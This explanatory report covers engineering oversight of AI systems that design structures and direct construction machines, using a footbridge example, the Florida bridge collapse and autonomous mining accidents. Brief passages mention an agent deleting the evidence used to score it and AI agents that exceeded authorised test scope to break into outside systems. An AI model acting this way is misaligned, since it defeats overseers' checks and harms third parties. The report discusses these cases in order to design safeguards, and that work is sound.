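A design that complies with the code is safe only if somebody chose the right loads and noticed what the code left out. In the United States, a licensed professional engineer is normally responsible for this and seals the drawings. An AI design-and-build system can produce a finished design, with all its calculations, before the engineer is involved. An engineer who then seals it without reviewing it has probably broken the profession's rules and may not have made the structure any safer.

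### Responsible charge and Case 24-2

The rules depend on responsible charge, a licensed engineer's duty to direct engineering work throughout. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), cites a model law for American states that defines it as direct control and personal supervision of the work. NSPE says that the engineer must take part from conception to completion, and that someone who only reviews drawings after others have prepared them is not in responsible charge.

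NSPE's ethics board applied this definition to AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An experienced environmental engineer, "Engineer A", had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who had always reviewed Engineer A's drafts had recently retired. Engineer A used AI software for both tasks, including a newly released drafting tool that Engineer A had never used before.

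Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing its key facts with journal articles, but gave the plans only a cursory review and made a few adjustments to suit the site. The client then found that some dimensions did not line up and that the plans left out key safety features required by local regulations.

The board ruled that Engineer A had acted unethically by failing to keep responsible charge over the drafting tool and its output before sealing the document and giving it to the client. It did not object to the use of the tool itself. The board found that Engineer A had checked the report well enough, but had put the client's private information into an open AI tool without permission and had left out technical citations. Engineer A had no general duty to tell the client about the AI, although the board favoured doing so. An owner who wants to know whether AI was used should therefore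 require disclosure in the contract.

The board compared the software to an intern whose supervising engineer sets the constraints, challenges the intern's proposals and accepts a result only after understanding it. This follows the board's ruling about 35 years earlier that engineers could seal drawings made with computer-aided design if the work was under their direction and control.

Case 24-2 doesn't settle whether a very thorough review of an AI system's finished design would be enough, because Engineer A's review of the plans was so poor that it would have failed under almost any rule. The board accepted that thorough checking had kept the report's text under Engineer A's direction and control, even though the software wrote the first draft. But Engineer A had also gathered the material and guided the drafting, and a report is not a structural design. For designs, NSPE's definition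 explicitly requires more than a review afterwards.

A longer review therefore cannot make up for bringing in the engineer only to sign a finished design. The engineer has to join while there are still decisions to make. For the illustrative footbridge, this means agreeing the brief, choosing the loads and the ground strength, limiting the kinds of layout the system may search, and rejecting unsuitable layouts along the way. This would have given the engineer a good chance to ask about vibration before the search began.

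Some licensing boards ask for more. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors' *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require an engineer who uses AI to oversee all input data and be able to reproduce the output without AI. If an AI system searches 10,000 layouts, an engineer could not repeat the search by hand but could recalculate the strength, sag and frequency of the chosen layout with ordinary software. That is probably enough to protect the public, but a supplier should ask the board whether it agrees.

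Other states have gone less far. In *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors (2026) sent its licensees a national position statement on AI in January 2026, but Idaho had not made the statement part of its law. The board noted that engineers across the country were using AI to produce more plans and analyses.

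### Where the professional bodies differ

Professional bodies agree that the engineer stays responsible. Many European countries give engineers the authority to certify work, and Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) describes that authority as personal and impossible to delegate to a tool. The note advises engineers to treat AI output as preliminary input that they must verify.

The ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of a trade body for American engineering firms, interviewed 21 people, including firm leaders, public owners, insurers, lawyers and licensing officials, for *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026). They largely agreed that AI does not create liability by itself, and that firms become liable when their engineers rely on its errors without proper care. The licensing officials stressed that engineers must stay involved throughout the work and know enough to evaluate it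 independently. The institute chose its interviewees deliberately and warns that their agreement does not measure opinion across the profession.

Several interviewees saw AI as one more engineering tool, like structural analysis software. This comparison works for a program that does a calculation an engineer requests, such as how far a given beam will sag, but less well for a design-and-build system, which also chooses which beams to analyze. The institute expects review to become harder as AI improves, because engineers will have to find subtle errors in persuasive work rather than obvious ones.

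NSPE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argued that people who design, develop or oversee AI with a direct effect on public safety should meet the standards of professional licensure. A later version of the statement includes people who deploy the AI, and holds upgrades to the same standard of care as the original launch. This would help with design-and-build systems, because the engineer who seals a bridge design may have no way to find a fault in the supplier's software, whereas a licensed engineer at the supplier could be held responsible for it. NSPE represents licensed engineers, who would gain work from the change, but the gap in responsibility exists regardless.

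### Independent checks and the Florida bridge

The engineer in responsible charge can't also provide the independent check, because someone who has helped shape a design from the beginning shares its assumptions and will tend to overlook its mistakes. A complex structure therefore needs a second engineer to check the design.

Jurisdictions differ in who checks a design and how. British rules for highway structures set the level of checking by the structure's complexity, and a separate organisation must check the most complex ones without using the designer's calculations. In Germany, a state-recognised checking engineer reviews the structural calculations for many larger buildings, often on behalf of the building authority and for a fee set by regulation. In Florida, the designer could choose the checker and negotiate the price.

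The weakness of the Florida arrangement became clear on 15 March 2018, when an unfinished footbridge at Florida International University collapsed onto a busy road in Miami. The collapse killed one worker and five people in vehicles and injured ten others. The 53-metre concrete span failed at the joint between two truss members and the deck. According to Construction Dive, the force on the joint was almost double what the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had calculated, and FIGG had overestimated the joint's strength.

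The most detailed account is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida* (2019). Florida's rules required an independent check of the design with different programs and processes. FIGG, the designer, had planned to use another of its own offices until the state transport department insisted on a separate firm. Louis Berger offered to do the check for $110,000 in ten weeks, but two competitors bid less. Louis Berger eventually agreed to $61,000 and seven weeks, with no change to the written scope.

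Louis Berger used a different program but analysed only the completed bridge as a whole, not the individual joints or the stages of construction, so it missed the weak joint. Its engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the connections, but that the agreed budget and time did not cover this. He still certified that the plans met the requirements.

Louis Berger was also not qualified for the job. The transport department had rejected its application to check complex concrete bridges in 2013, but a technical error put the firm on the department's online list of qualified companies. Neither FIGG nor the department checked further. The NTSB concluded that the collapse might not have happened if the state's manual had required a qualified checker to verify the forces in every joint.

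An owner using a design-and-build system should appoint and pay the checker, and the two should agree which joints, load cases and construction stages will be checked before they discuss the fee. The certificate should name everything the checker did not analyse. These precautions are more important with an AI system, because it can add hundreds of pages of calculations to the checker's work without adding to the budget.

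The engineers had another chance to prevent the deaths. Cracks appeared at least three weeks before the collapse, and some grew to more than 40 times the width that engineers generally accept in reinforced concrete. FIGG repeatedly assured the other companies that the cracks were not a safety issue. It recommended retightening steel rods inside one truss member, and the bridge fell immediately after a crew did so. The NTSB calculated that tightening the rods pushed the joint sideways about 1.6 times as hard as it clamped the joint together. No independent engineer had reviewed the retightening plan, and six traffic lanes under the bridge were open.

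### Decisions to keep with people

An owner should reserve at least five kinds of decision for people: the purpose of the structure, the acceptable risk, the assumptions about ground and loads, departures from the code, and the release of hold points.

The purpose of a structure depends on what people want. A design-and-build system can draft the brief for a footbridge and ask about anything missing, but engineering data can't settle whether a gentler ramp for wheelchair users is worth losing a row of parking spaces. Residents may disagree about that, and an elected council can make the choice and defend it.

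Someone accountable to the people exposed to the risk also needs to decide how much risk is acceptable. Drivers under the footbridge carry some of the risk without choosing it. Once people have set a target, such as a failure probability of 7 in 100,000 over 50 years, the system can design to it. If the system could also choose the target, it could easily save steel by accepting slightly more risk.

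Assumptions about ground and loads need an engineer because every later calculation inherits their errors. The Florida joint provides a good example. Its strength against sliding, up to certain limits, was

R = 0.9 × (A f + P),

where A is the area of the steel bars crossing the joint, f the stress at which they yield, and P the force pressing the two sides together. Part of P came from the bridge's own weight, and FIGG multiplied that weight by 1.25. Engineers often increase weights in this way to be cautious, because weight is usually a load that the structure must resist. Here the weight helped the joint, so the increase made it look stronger.

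The Federal Highway Administration strongly recommends a factor of 0.90 for this calculation and considers 1.0 the highest reasonable value. FIGG's factor of 1.25 overstated the help from the weight by 39 percent relative to the recommended value (1.25 / 0.90 = 1.39). But the bridge code did not explicitly require the lower factor, so a program that checked only the wording of the code could have approved the calculation. An engineer who understood how the weight acted at that joint would have been more likely to object.

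Departures from the code should be approved by an engineer who gains nothing from them. An optimiser rewarded for saving steel benefits from every exception, so it should not approve its own. Florida's rules treated new bridge types, new materials and unusual connections as reasons for an independent review. The same triggers would work well for an AI system's designs because people can check for them in the drawings without relying on the system's own estimate of how unusual its design is.

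A hold point is a stage at which construction must stop until a named person releases the hold. For the footbridge, the most important one comes before the crane lifts the span over the road. This decision is hard to delegate to an AI system because a mistake may be impossible to reverse and because it depends partly on the actual condition of the steel, the crane and the road closure. A system working to a schedule may also have learned to prefer going ahead.

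The person who releases the hold point must be free to refuse. According to ethics training material from North Carolina's transport department (NCDOT, 2026), engineers in the state must notify the employer, the client and the regulators of the possible consequences if somebody overrules their professional judgement and endangers the public. An owner could support this duty by promising in the contract that the engineer will not lose the job or the fee for refusing. If the hold point involves a design fault, as the cracks in Florida did, somebody other than the designer should also review the repair.

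Humans need not keep all of these responsibilities permanently. A more capable AI system would still lack the authority to decide what a town wants or how much risk its residents should accept. But engineers could give a system a larger role in choosing ground strengths if its predictions matched the measured resistance of piles over many projects. They might then review only the predictions that differ from the measurements or concern unusual ground.

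### How many engineers the review needs

A design-and-build system can produce revisions much faster than people can review them. Suppose that a supplier's system issues 300 revisions a week across several projects, and that an engineer needs 40 minutes to review each. The work takes

300 × 40 / 60 = 200 hours a week,

or five engineers working 40 hours each. All these figures are illustrative. Five is also the bare minimum. If the system issues 330 revisions one week, the engineers fall 20 hours behind and have no spare time to catch up. If each of them can manage only 25 hours of careful review a week, the supplier needs eight.

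The supplier could respond in several ways.

| Response | Illustrative arrangement | Review time per week |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer revisions | 15 packages of combined changes, 4 hours each | 60 hours |
| Review by risk | 30 risky revisions at 2 hours each, plus 27 of the other 270 at 40 minutes each | 78 hours |
| Automated first checks | Programs reject 210 revisions, and engineers review the other 90 | 60 hours |
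| More staff | Engineers review all 300 | 200 hours |

Reducing the number of revisions submitted for review is usually the best place to start. Nobody will build the thousands of layouts that a search discards, so engineers need to review only the designs the system submits. Combining changes into one package also lets an engineer see how they affect one another. But each package takes longer to review, and one bad change can delay several good ones.

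Review by risk saves time if somebody can tell which revisions are risky. Suppose that three of the 270 supposedly minor revisions contain serious errors. If engineers choose 27 of them at random, the chance that they miss all three is

(243/270) × (242/269) × (241/268) ≈ 73 percent.

Random checks at this rate are therefore a poor way to find rare errors, although they can reveal frequent sorting mistakes. The supplier should sort the revisions by fixed rules that engineers have written, rather than let the system grade its own changes. For example, the rules could treat every change to a joint, a support or a lifting point as risky.

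Automated first checks can examine every structural member and every load, and they remove faults that a program can recognise. The remaining designs can still be hard to review, because any errors left are ones the program missed, and engineers may check less carefully when a design has already passed a test. Engineers should know exactly what the program tested, and they should not count a language model's approval as a pass.

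Hiring more engineers allows human review of every revision, but it divides the work. Each of five engineers might see a fifth of the changes to a bridge, and none of them would understand the whole design well enough to be in responsible charge of it. Missed errors would also still increase with the number of revisions. If engineers review 300 revisions a week, one in 100 has a serious error, and they catch 90 percent of those errors, they will still miss about three every ten weeks.

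Most suppliers should probably limit submissions first, then automate the routine checks, and then hire enough engineers to review the rest in full. If a supplier cannot find enough engineers, the system should wait. The town with one footbridge hardly faces this problem, because it can freeze the design and have engineers spend a week on it.

### How well people catch a machine's errors

The calculations above assume that engineers will find the errors if they have enough time, but automation bias makes this uncertain. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. Design review is especially prone to errors of omission. In Case 24-2, the safety features were missing from the plans, so Engineer A had nothing on the page to question.

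Most experiments study commission because it is easier to measure than omission. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then change their answer. They abandoned their own answer for incorrect advice at rates of 9.0 percent in one sample and 3.9 percent in the other. These rates are fairly low, but the experiment could not measure omission because participants had no chance to correct anything before they saw a recommendation.

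The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. Design-review software would encourage the same behaviour if engineers could accept a design with one click but had to fill in a two-page form to reject it.

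Engineers may be less prone to automation bias than the participants in many studies of it. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. Studies in which experts did work resembling their own jobs found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

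None of this measures how well engineers find errors in a structural design. Engineers know the subject, and the risk of losing their licence should make them careful. But a medical image or an online task takes minutes to judge, whereas a bridge design may contain thousands of numbers, and a mistake may go unnoticed for years. The effect of a tight schedule is also unclear, since *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed.

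Some precautions take little effort and are worth taking anyway. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI system if they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. For the footbridge, the engineer could have written down an expected sag, weight and natural frequency before opening the system's results. A hand estimate of about 2 vibrations per second would have cast doubt on the engine's figure of 4.6, which came from treating the ends of the span as clamped.

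According to *Trusting the Tool*, written explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. The system should therefore give engineers something they can check quickly, such as the force in each member that carries load from the deck to the ground. A fluent paragraph about why the layout is efficient could make their review worse.

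### Whether a signature makes a structure safer

Critics of compulsory human approval can point out that human error is behind many structural failures. The Sleipner platform's engineers relied on a computer model that underestimated the shear in its walls, and the Florida bridge's designers miscalculated a joint. A licensed firm designed that bridge, another firm sealed certificates for it, and the designer's engineers looked at the cracks and saw no danger. None of these approvals prevented the collapse, although they helped establish who was responsible.

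A program would also not have skipped the joints to save $49,000. Once engineers have set up a suitable model, checking every joint at every stage of construction costs little more than checking a few. If an engineer signs the design after looking through the results for 20 minutes, the signature may make that engineer legally liable but add very little safety. The ACEC Research Institute suggests that firms may one day have to explain why they did not use AI to help review a design.

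This argument is strong against relying on an engineer's signature at the end, but weaker against involving an engineer throughout. Louis Berger's failure is weak evidence of how well a full check works, because the firm did not carry one out. Its engineer had suggested examining the connections, and more time and money might have been enough for the firm to find the weak joint. Someone also has to tell the program which joints, stages and loads to analyse. A program that used FIGG's factor of 1.25 would have repeated the mistake at every joint where weight helps.

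Liability may also improve checking. If people accept a machine's mistakes partly because they have no stake in the result, an engineer who could lose a licence has a reason to look harder. This works only if the engineer has the time to find errors and the power to refuse the design. Otherwise, liability punishes engineers for errors they had no real chance to catch.

The value of an engineer's review depends on how many errors it catches that the automated checks missed. Suppose the automated checks catch 90 percent of serious errors. If an engineer working independently catches 80 percent of the rest, 2 percent of all serious errors remain (0.10 × 0.20). If the engineer mostly trusts the automated checks and catches only 20 percent of the rest, 8 percent remain, and no one can tell from the engineer's signature which kind of review took place.

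To test which case is closer to the truth, researchers could plant known errors in realistic designs, including missing requirements, wrong supports and unsafe lifting stages. They could then compare how many errors are caught by automated checks alone, engineers alone, engineers who see the automated results first, and engineers who record their own judgement first. Each group would need to face about 80 planted errors for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60 to 80 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. The number would be higher if each engineer reviewed many errors, because one person's results tend to be alike. The researchers should also count false alarms and any new errors that the engineers introduce.

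Records from real projects would also help. For each design that passed the automated checks, a supplier could log every serious fault engineers then found, how long their review took, and what they changed. Counting collapses instead would take far too long. If engineers found almost nothing in either the experiment or the logs, owners would have good grounds to stop requiring an engineer's final signature and spend the money on better models and more tests. That finding would not justify removing people from decisions about a project's purpose and acceptable risk, because those decisions do not depend on who is better at finding errors.

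## Supervising construction by machines

People can die during construction even when the design has passed every check. The Florida footbridge, for example, collapsed before it opened. When machines do the building, supervisors have to keep people clear of the machines, keep the half-built structure standing, and confirm that the result matches the approved design.

### What can go wrong on site

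Taking the operator out of the cab protects the operator, but surveyors, welders and mechanics still work nearby, and a machine can strike them.

Structures can also collapse during construction, and machines can tip over. A structure is often weakest before it is complete, because the bolts and braces that will hold it are not yet in place. Excavations are similarly weak until they are propped. Equipment World, citing the American regulator OSHA, reports that 18 workers died in trench collapses in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. In June 2026 an excavator overturned while lifting a bundle of pipes, and its bucket killed a worker who was helping, according to the Hong Kong Labour Department's *Worker Struck by Overturned Excavator*. The department does not describe the excavator as autonomous, but a driverless one could tip over in the same way.

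Machines can depart from the drawings, and they repeat a mistake quickly. Each piling machine at Hyperion drives roughly 100 piles a day, so a positioning error that nobody notices until the evening may affect all of that day's piles. Some errors, such as reinforcing bars that are too short, can no longer be seen once the concrete has set. Longer bars might have saved the Sleipner platform.

### Keeping machines away from people

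Most of the evidence on how to protect people around autonomous machines comes from mines, because driverless trucks have worked in them for more than ten years. The code of practice *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015) recommends keeping autonomous machines apart from staffed ones where possible, with further layers of protection in case that separation fails.

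Several safeguards failed together at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales on 27 May 2019. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes how a bulldozer reversed into a 120-tonne excavator with a person in the cab. The dozer pushed the excavator about 1.5 metres sideways and kept hitting it while still driving toward its programmed position. It stopped after about 14 seconds, when its control system detected its tracks slipping. The excavator operator was unhurt.

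The outermost layer of protection is a bounded work area. Wilpinjong had two electronic boundaries, one that raised an alarm when a tracked vehicle entered and one that stopped the dozers from leaving. Neither helped, because the excavator was supposed to be inside both. An earth bank should have separated it from the dozers' lanes, but there was none behind the lane where this dozer was working, and inspections had missed this. A footbridge site also needs barriers inside the outer fence, around each machine that works near people.

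The boundaries in the software also have to match the markings on the ground. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a control room that sent an autonomous truck round a turning loop that was not marked on the ground. The truck was travelling at about 40 kilometres per hour and could not stop before it hit a water cart, whose driver had minor injuries.

The next layer detects people who get past the barriers. The Wilpinjong excavator lacked one of the mine's two tracking systems, and a damaged sensor had disabled the other, so neither the dozers nor their remote operator had its position. The mine had earlier considered fitting collision avoidance to such machines but decided it was not reasonably practicable. After the accident, it fitted a system that gives an alert when a dozer comes within 25 metres of the excavator and stops the dozer at 20 metres.

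The mine then stopped relying on earth banks, which had been hard to maintain because the dozers moved so often. An owner with a smaller site should probably use both earth banks and an electronic system, since the electronic system can fail without anyone noticing. Nobody should enter without a working tracker, and the machines also need cameras or laser scanners that can detect a person without a tracker.

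Detection helps only if the machine can stop in the distance available, which is

d = vt + v²/2a,

where v is the speed, t the response time and a the braking rate. With illustrative values of 1 second and 2.5 metres per second squared, a truck needs 36 metres to stop from 40 kilometres per hour but only 4.3 metres from 10. If wet ground reduces the braking rate to 1 metre per second squared, the 36 metres become 73.

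The limits on speed and force therefore have to account for the weather. In March 2019 two autonomous trucks collided in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar mine while travelling at 27 and 14 kilometres per hour. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* points out that the state's code gives no guidance on heavy rain beyond a general statement about suspending work in adverse weather. The footbridge's site rules should set a speed limit for wet ground and the level of rainfall at which work stops.

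Force limits suit light machines. A welding arm can stop when it touches someone, but a piling machine needs enough force to drive a pile, and that much force can injure a person. On heavy machines, a force limit mainly protects the structure, so people have to stay out of reach.

### A simple controller behind the complex one

An AI system that directs a crane may be too complicated to verify fully. Engineers can add a monitor that checks each command against a few fixed limits on load, reach and work area. If a command could take the crane past a limit, a simple controller takes over and moves the load to a safe position. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the simple controller and the mechanism that switches control. This arrangement can keep the crane within the limits despite many kinds of mistakes by the AI system.

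The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still succeed. Suppose the load is moving at 0.5 metres per second, the takeover takes 0.4 seconds, and the controller slows the load at only 0.1 metres per second squared to avoid making it swing. The formula for stopping distance gives

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5² / (2 × 0.1) = 1.45 metres.

If the position sensor may be wrong by 0.3 metres, the takeover has to start 1.75 metres before the boundary.

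The monitor needs its own sensors, or one bad reading will mislead both controllers. It also must not take over too often, because crews will look for ways to switch off a device that keeps interrupting them. The new system at Wilpinjong partly allows for this by letting an operator override a proximity stop for 30 seconds to recover a dozer.

### Why a stopped machine can still be dangerous

An emergency stop is the last layer of protection, and anyone in danger should be able to use it. The excavator operator at Wilpinjong tried to radio for help, but the channel was busy, and by the time he got through on another channel, the dozer had stopped. Workers there now carry a device that stops every semi-autonomous dozer within 400 metres. The European Union's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, describes an autonomous excavator for which operators can install wired and wireless stops around the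 site. Wired stops are useful because they work without a radio signal.

A machine that has stopped may start again. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a near miss in which two autonomous trucks stopped after a communications trailer failed, and two workers went to drive them away by hand. The trucks were still connected. They had stopped because the system was keeping a protective zone around nearby vehicles that had lost their connection. When somebody deactivated the last of those vehicles, the zone disappeared and the trucks drove off while the workers were trying to board. One worker reached the cab and took control, and the other got out of the way.

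At least two other accidents followed this pattern. An excavator operator at a Queensland mine got out of the cab during a communications failure. The connection returned while the operator was on the way back, and a truck hit the excavator, according to *Autonomous truck hits excavator at Qld mine* in Australia's Mining Monthly. The state's chief inspector of coal mines told the publication that the equipment had no defects. In Western Australia, a truck that had stopped when it lost its wireless signal reversed into a parked truck after the signal came back.

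A machine should therefore never restart just because its signal has returned. A person should first check that the area is clear, and nobody should approach a machine until someone has locked it off. WorkSafe WA told mines to define the states in which people can safely approach a truck and to make those states recognisable on the ground.

Stopping can also leave a structure in a dangerous position. Suppose the town has approved a deeper, 40-tonne truss for the footbridge, and two cranes are lifting it into place, one at each end. The west end is resting on its bearing but nobody has fixed it there, and the east end is still hanging when somebody presses the emergency stop.

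The crane's brakes hold, and for the moment the bridge is safe. But wind pushes the span sideways with a force

F = ½ρv²A,

where ρ is the density of air (1.25 kilograms per cubic metre), v the wind speed and A the effective area of the steel, here 80 square metres. At 8 metres per second the force is 3.2 kilonewtons, of which each end takes half. The west end presses down with 196 kilonewtons on a bearing that lets the steel slide as it expands. With a friction coefficient of 0.05, the bearing resists up to 9.8 kilonewtons, so the span stays where it is.

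Three hours later the crew is still looking for the fault. Gusts now reach 20 metres per second and push on each end with a force of 10 kilonewtons. The west end can start to slide off its bearing, and the east end, hanging from 15 metres of rope, moves nearly 0.8 metres sideways.

### A safe state for each stage

A safe state is one in which the structure and the machines can remain, without further action, until people have solved the problem. Alt and colleagues warn that safe states and the transitions between them are hard to specify, and give the example of a robot in a kitchen with a child. Safe states are much easier to specify for a bridge lift because it has few stages, and the engineers can define a safe state for each one before work starts.

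| Stage | Safe state | What to do until then |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a pile | Hammer lowered, pile deep enough to stand alone | Keep the pile clamped in the machine |
| Standing up a support | Column bolted and braced | Keep the crane attached |
| Lifting the span | Span back on its trestles | Lower it again |
| Crossing the road | Span on its trestles or clamped to its supports | Move to whichever is safer to reach |
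| One end landed | Both ends down and clamped | Lower the other end, then fit the clamps |
| Both ends landed | Temporary clamps on both ends | Keep the slings attached |
| Final fixing | All bolts tight and inspected, slings removed | Keep the clamps on |

The road stays closed from when the span leaves the trestles until the final fixing is complete. Each safe state also needs a wind limit, because clamps that hold in one storm may fail in a stronger one.

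An emergency stop during the crossing should halt both cranes together, and a verified controller should then move the span slowly to the planned safe state. The cranes need backup power to do this. If a person is under the span or a sling is failing, even slow movement may be the wrong choice, so the lift supervisor must be able to keep everything still.

### What the accident records show

*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) examines 53 summaries of incidents with autonomous haul trucks in Western Australia between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of the incidents, a vehicle with a driver entered an autonomous truck's path, and seven of these ended in a collision. In another ten, trucks lost traction, typically on wet roads. Some drivers had misread or been distracted by the screen meant to show them where the trucks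 were. In one case, a driver passed within 10 metres of a turning truck without stopping, perhaps because they trusted it to brake.

These summaries do not give an accident rate. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, recorded 998 incidents at one mine. Between the financial years 2014 and 2018, driverless trucks averaged 866 incidents per million hours, about 11 percent fewer than the 968 for trucks with drivers. Yet Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the same study as showing that the mine's incident rate fell by more than 90 percent over the four years in which it introduced driverless trucks.

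The two figures can both be right, since one compares types of truck and the other compares the mine at different times. But an 11 percent difference between the trucks cannot by itself explain a 90 percent fall, so the mine or its trucks probably improved in other ways. The mining company Rio Tinto reports about a tenth as many near-collisions at its autonomous sites, while Pascoe and colleagues found that the main hazard changed from drivers' awareness to the condition of the road. Driverless trucks probably reduce collisions, but owners cannot expect every kind of incident to fall as much.

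Autonomous mining trucks have continued to have accidents. In August 2025 a union at the Escondida copper mine in Chile said that one had hit a loading shovel and that another had overturned the week before. BHP, which runs the mine, told El Diario de Antofagasta that one of the incidents dated from March and that the collision had put nobody at risk (*Trabajadores denuncian incidentes en camiones autónomos de Escondida*). On 12 November 2026 an autonomous truck at Chile's Centinela mine fell over an edge after losing its connection, again without injuries. Diario El Zonda's *Un camión sin conductor cayó en una mina de Antofagasta* reports that investigators had not established whether the lost connection caused the fall. Diario Huarpe's *Camión autónomo cayó en una mina de Chile tras perder señal* suggests that the remote operator could no longer steer or brake, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

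Trucks with human drivers are also involved in fatal accidents. In July 2026, a passenger in a light vehicle died in a collision with one at a Queensland coal mine, according to *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026), an alert from RSHQ, the state's mining safety regulator.

No official investigation of an accident involving an autonomous construction machine in 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. This is only slightly reassuring, because few such machines are in use. Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off*, reports that Bedrock's excavators are working in Texas and Nevada. Even if such machines had completed 100,000 hours without a serious accident, the true rate could be as high as 3 per 100,000 hours, at 95 percent confidence.

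### Comparing the bridge with the drawings

Supervisors check the built structure by surveying its shape, testing its materials and applying test loads. At least some of the measurements should come from instruments that the design-and-build system cannot adjust, because a self-modifying agent has already deleted the evidence used to score it.

A survey compares measured positions with the design model. It has to allow for temperature, because a 40-metre steel span shortens by about half a millimetre for each degree of cooling. A span that fits exactly in a workshop at 20 °C will be 7 millimetres shorter on site at 5 °C.

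Engineers should set each tolerance by calculating how much a deviation weakens the structure. If the design allows a 5 percent loss of strength, the example support column with closer ties can bow by up to 4.7 millimetres, according to the earlier buckling formula. If the survey may be wrong by 1 millimetre, a column should pass only if its measured bow is 3.7 millimetres or less.

Small deviations can add up. Ten sections that are each 4 millimetres too long are all within a tolerance of 5 millimetres, but when a robot joins them, the span is 40 millimetres too long and may not fit. The span therefore needs its own tolerance.

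Surveys cannot show the quality of the steel, the concrete or the inside of a weld, so inspectors have to test samples. If one weld in 20 is bad, a random sample of 20 has a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of containing no bad welds. Inspectors should therefore test every weld whose failure could bring down the span, and sample only the rest. They also have to check the reinforcement before concrete covers it.

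For a load test, the crew could spread water tanks weighing 300 kilonewtons in total along the deck, half the weight of the design crowd. The approved stiffness predicts a sag of 8.9 millimetres, excluding any settlement of the supports. The required natural frequency of at least 5 hertz limits the sag to 9.6 millimetres. A sag of 10.5 millimetres would imply a frequency of about 4.8 hertz, and the bridge should stay closed. If the deck does not return to its original level when the tanks are empty, some bolts may have slipped or steel may have stretched permanently. The test measures the bridge's stiffness but does not show how much more than the test load it could carry.

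Work should stop at a hold point whenever a measurement is missing, is outside its tolerance, or differs from a second instrument's reading. It should also stop if a delivery differs from the specification, piles meet less resistance than the design assumed, or unpredicted cracks appear.

### When the system redesigns around its own mistake

Suppose the piling machine drives all the piles for the east support 300 millimetres too far from the road. The system detects the error and proposes a new design that stretches the same truss to 40.3 metres. The natural frequency drops from 5.2 to 5.1 hertz, so the new design passes.

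This may be the best repair. Pulling out the piles would disturb the ground. Leaving the column where the drawings put it would load the piles off-centre. With a full crowd, each support carries 496 kilonewtons, so the piles would have to resist an extra moment of

496 × 0.3 ≈ 149 kilonewton metres.

Even so, the system should not be able to approve its own proposal. The engineers approved a 40-metre span, and a longer one needs the same checks. Also, nobody yet knows why the piles are in the wrong place. If the machine's satellite receiver is at fault, the piles on the other side and the survey used for the new design may be wrong too.

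A system that can always change the drawings to match what it has built will never exceed its tolerances, but each change uses up some of the margin. A third error of 300 millimetres in the same direction would bring the frequency below 5 hertz, even though each redesign would have looked minor.

Work should stop until a surveyor has measured the piles with a separate instrument and somebody has found the cause. The engineer can then compare the longer span with other repairs, such as extra piles, and should measure the lost margin against the originally approved design rather than the latest revision. The system can calculate the options, but its supplier should not choose among them, because a redesign will often cost the supplier the least.

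### What the system may do without approval

The contract should list what the system may order, change and command. A reasonable starting point for the footbridge would be as follows.

| | Without approval | With a named person's approval | Not during the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Fuel and approved parts, up to a spending limit | Substitute materials or new suppliers | Parts that alter its own safety functions |
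| Change | Routes, the order of piles, and welding settings within tested ranges | Dimensions, materials, joints or lifting methods | Tolerances, hold points, survey records or its own code |
| Command | Machines inside the marked area, in an approved sequence | A lift over the road, or a restart after an emergency stop | Machines outside the area, or any machine with its detectors off |

Permissions have to be built into accounts and equipment that the system cannot alter, because the system may not obey this list even when told to. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had gone beyond the authorised scope of security tests and broken into the systems of outside organisations.

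For example, the purchasing account could reject anything not on the approved list, and the cranes could need a key from the lift supervisor before they move over the road. The surveyor's records could go to a store that the system can read but not edit.

Approvals slow the work, and a tired supervisor may give them without checking the work. Making the system wait for one while a bridge span is in the air is dangerous. The lift supervisor should therefore approve the whole lift, including the route to each safe state, before the span leaves its trestles.

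## Which standards and laws apply

No single standard or law covers an AI system that designs a bridge and then directs the machines that build it. Some rules apply to the structure, and others apply to the machines, the software or the organisations that do the work. A standard is usually voluntary until a law or contract requires it, so an owner can use a contract to require more than the law does. The rules also differ in what a supplier may change after approval, which largely determines whether a self-modifying system can comply.

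### The structure

In most of Europe, the footbridge would have to meet the Eurocodes, a family of structural design standards headed by EN 1990. In the United States, ASCE 7 sets the loads for buildings and many other structures, but for a footbridge over a public road, highway agencies normally apply the bridge specifications of AASHTO, their national association.

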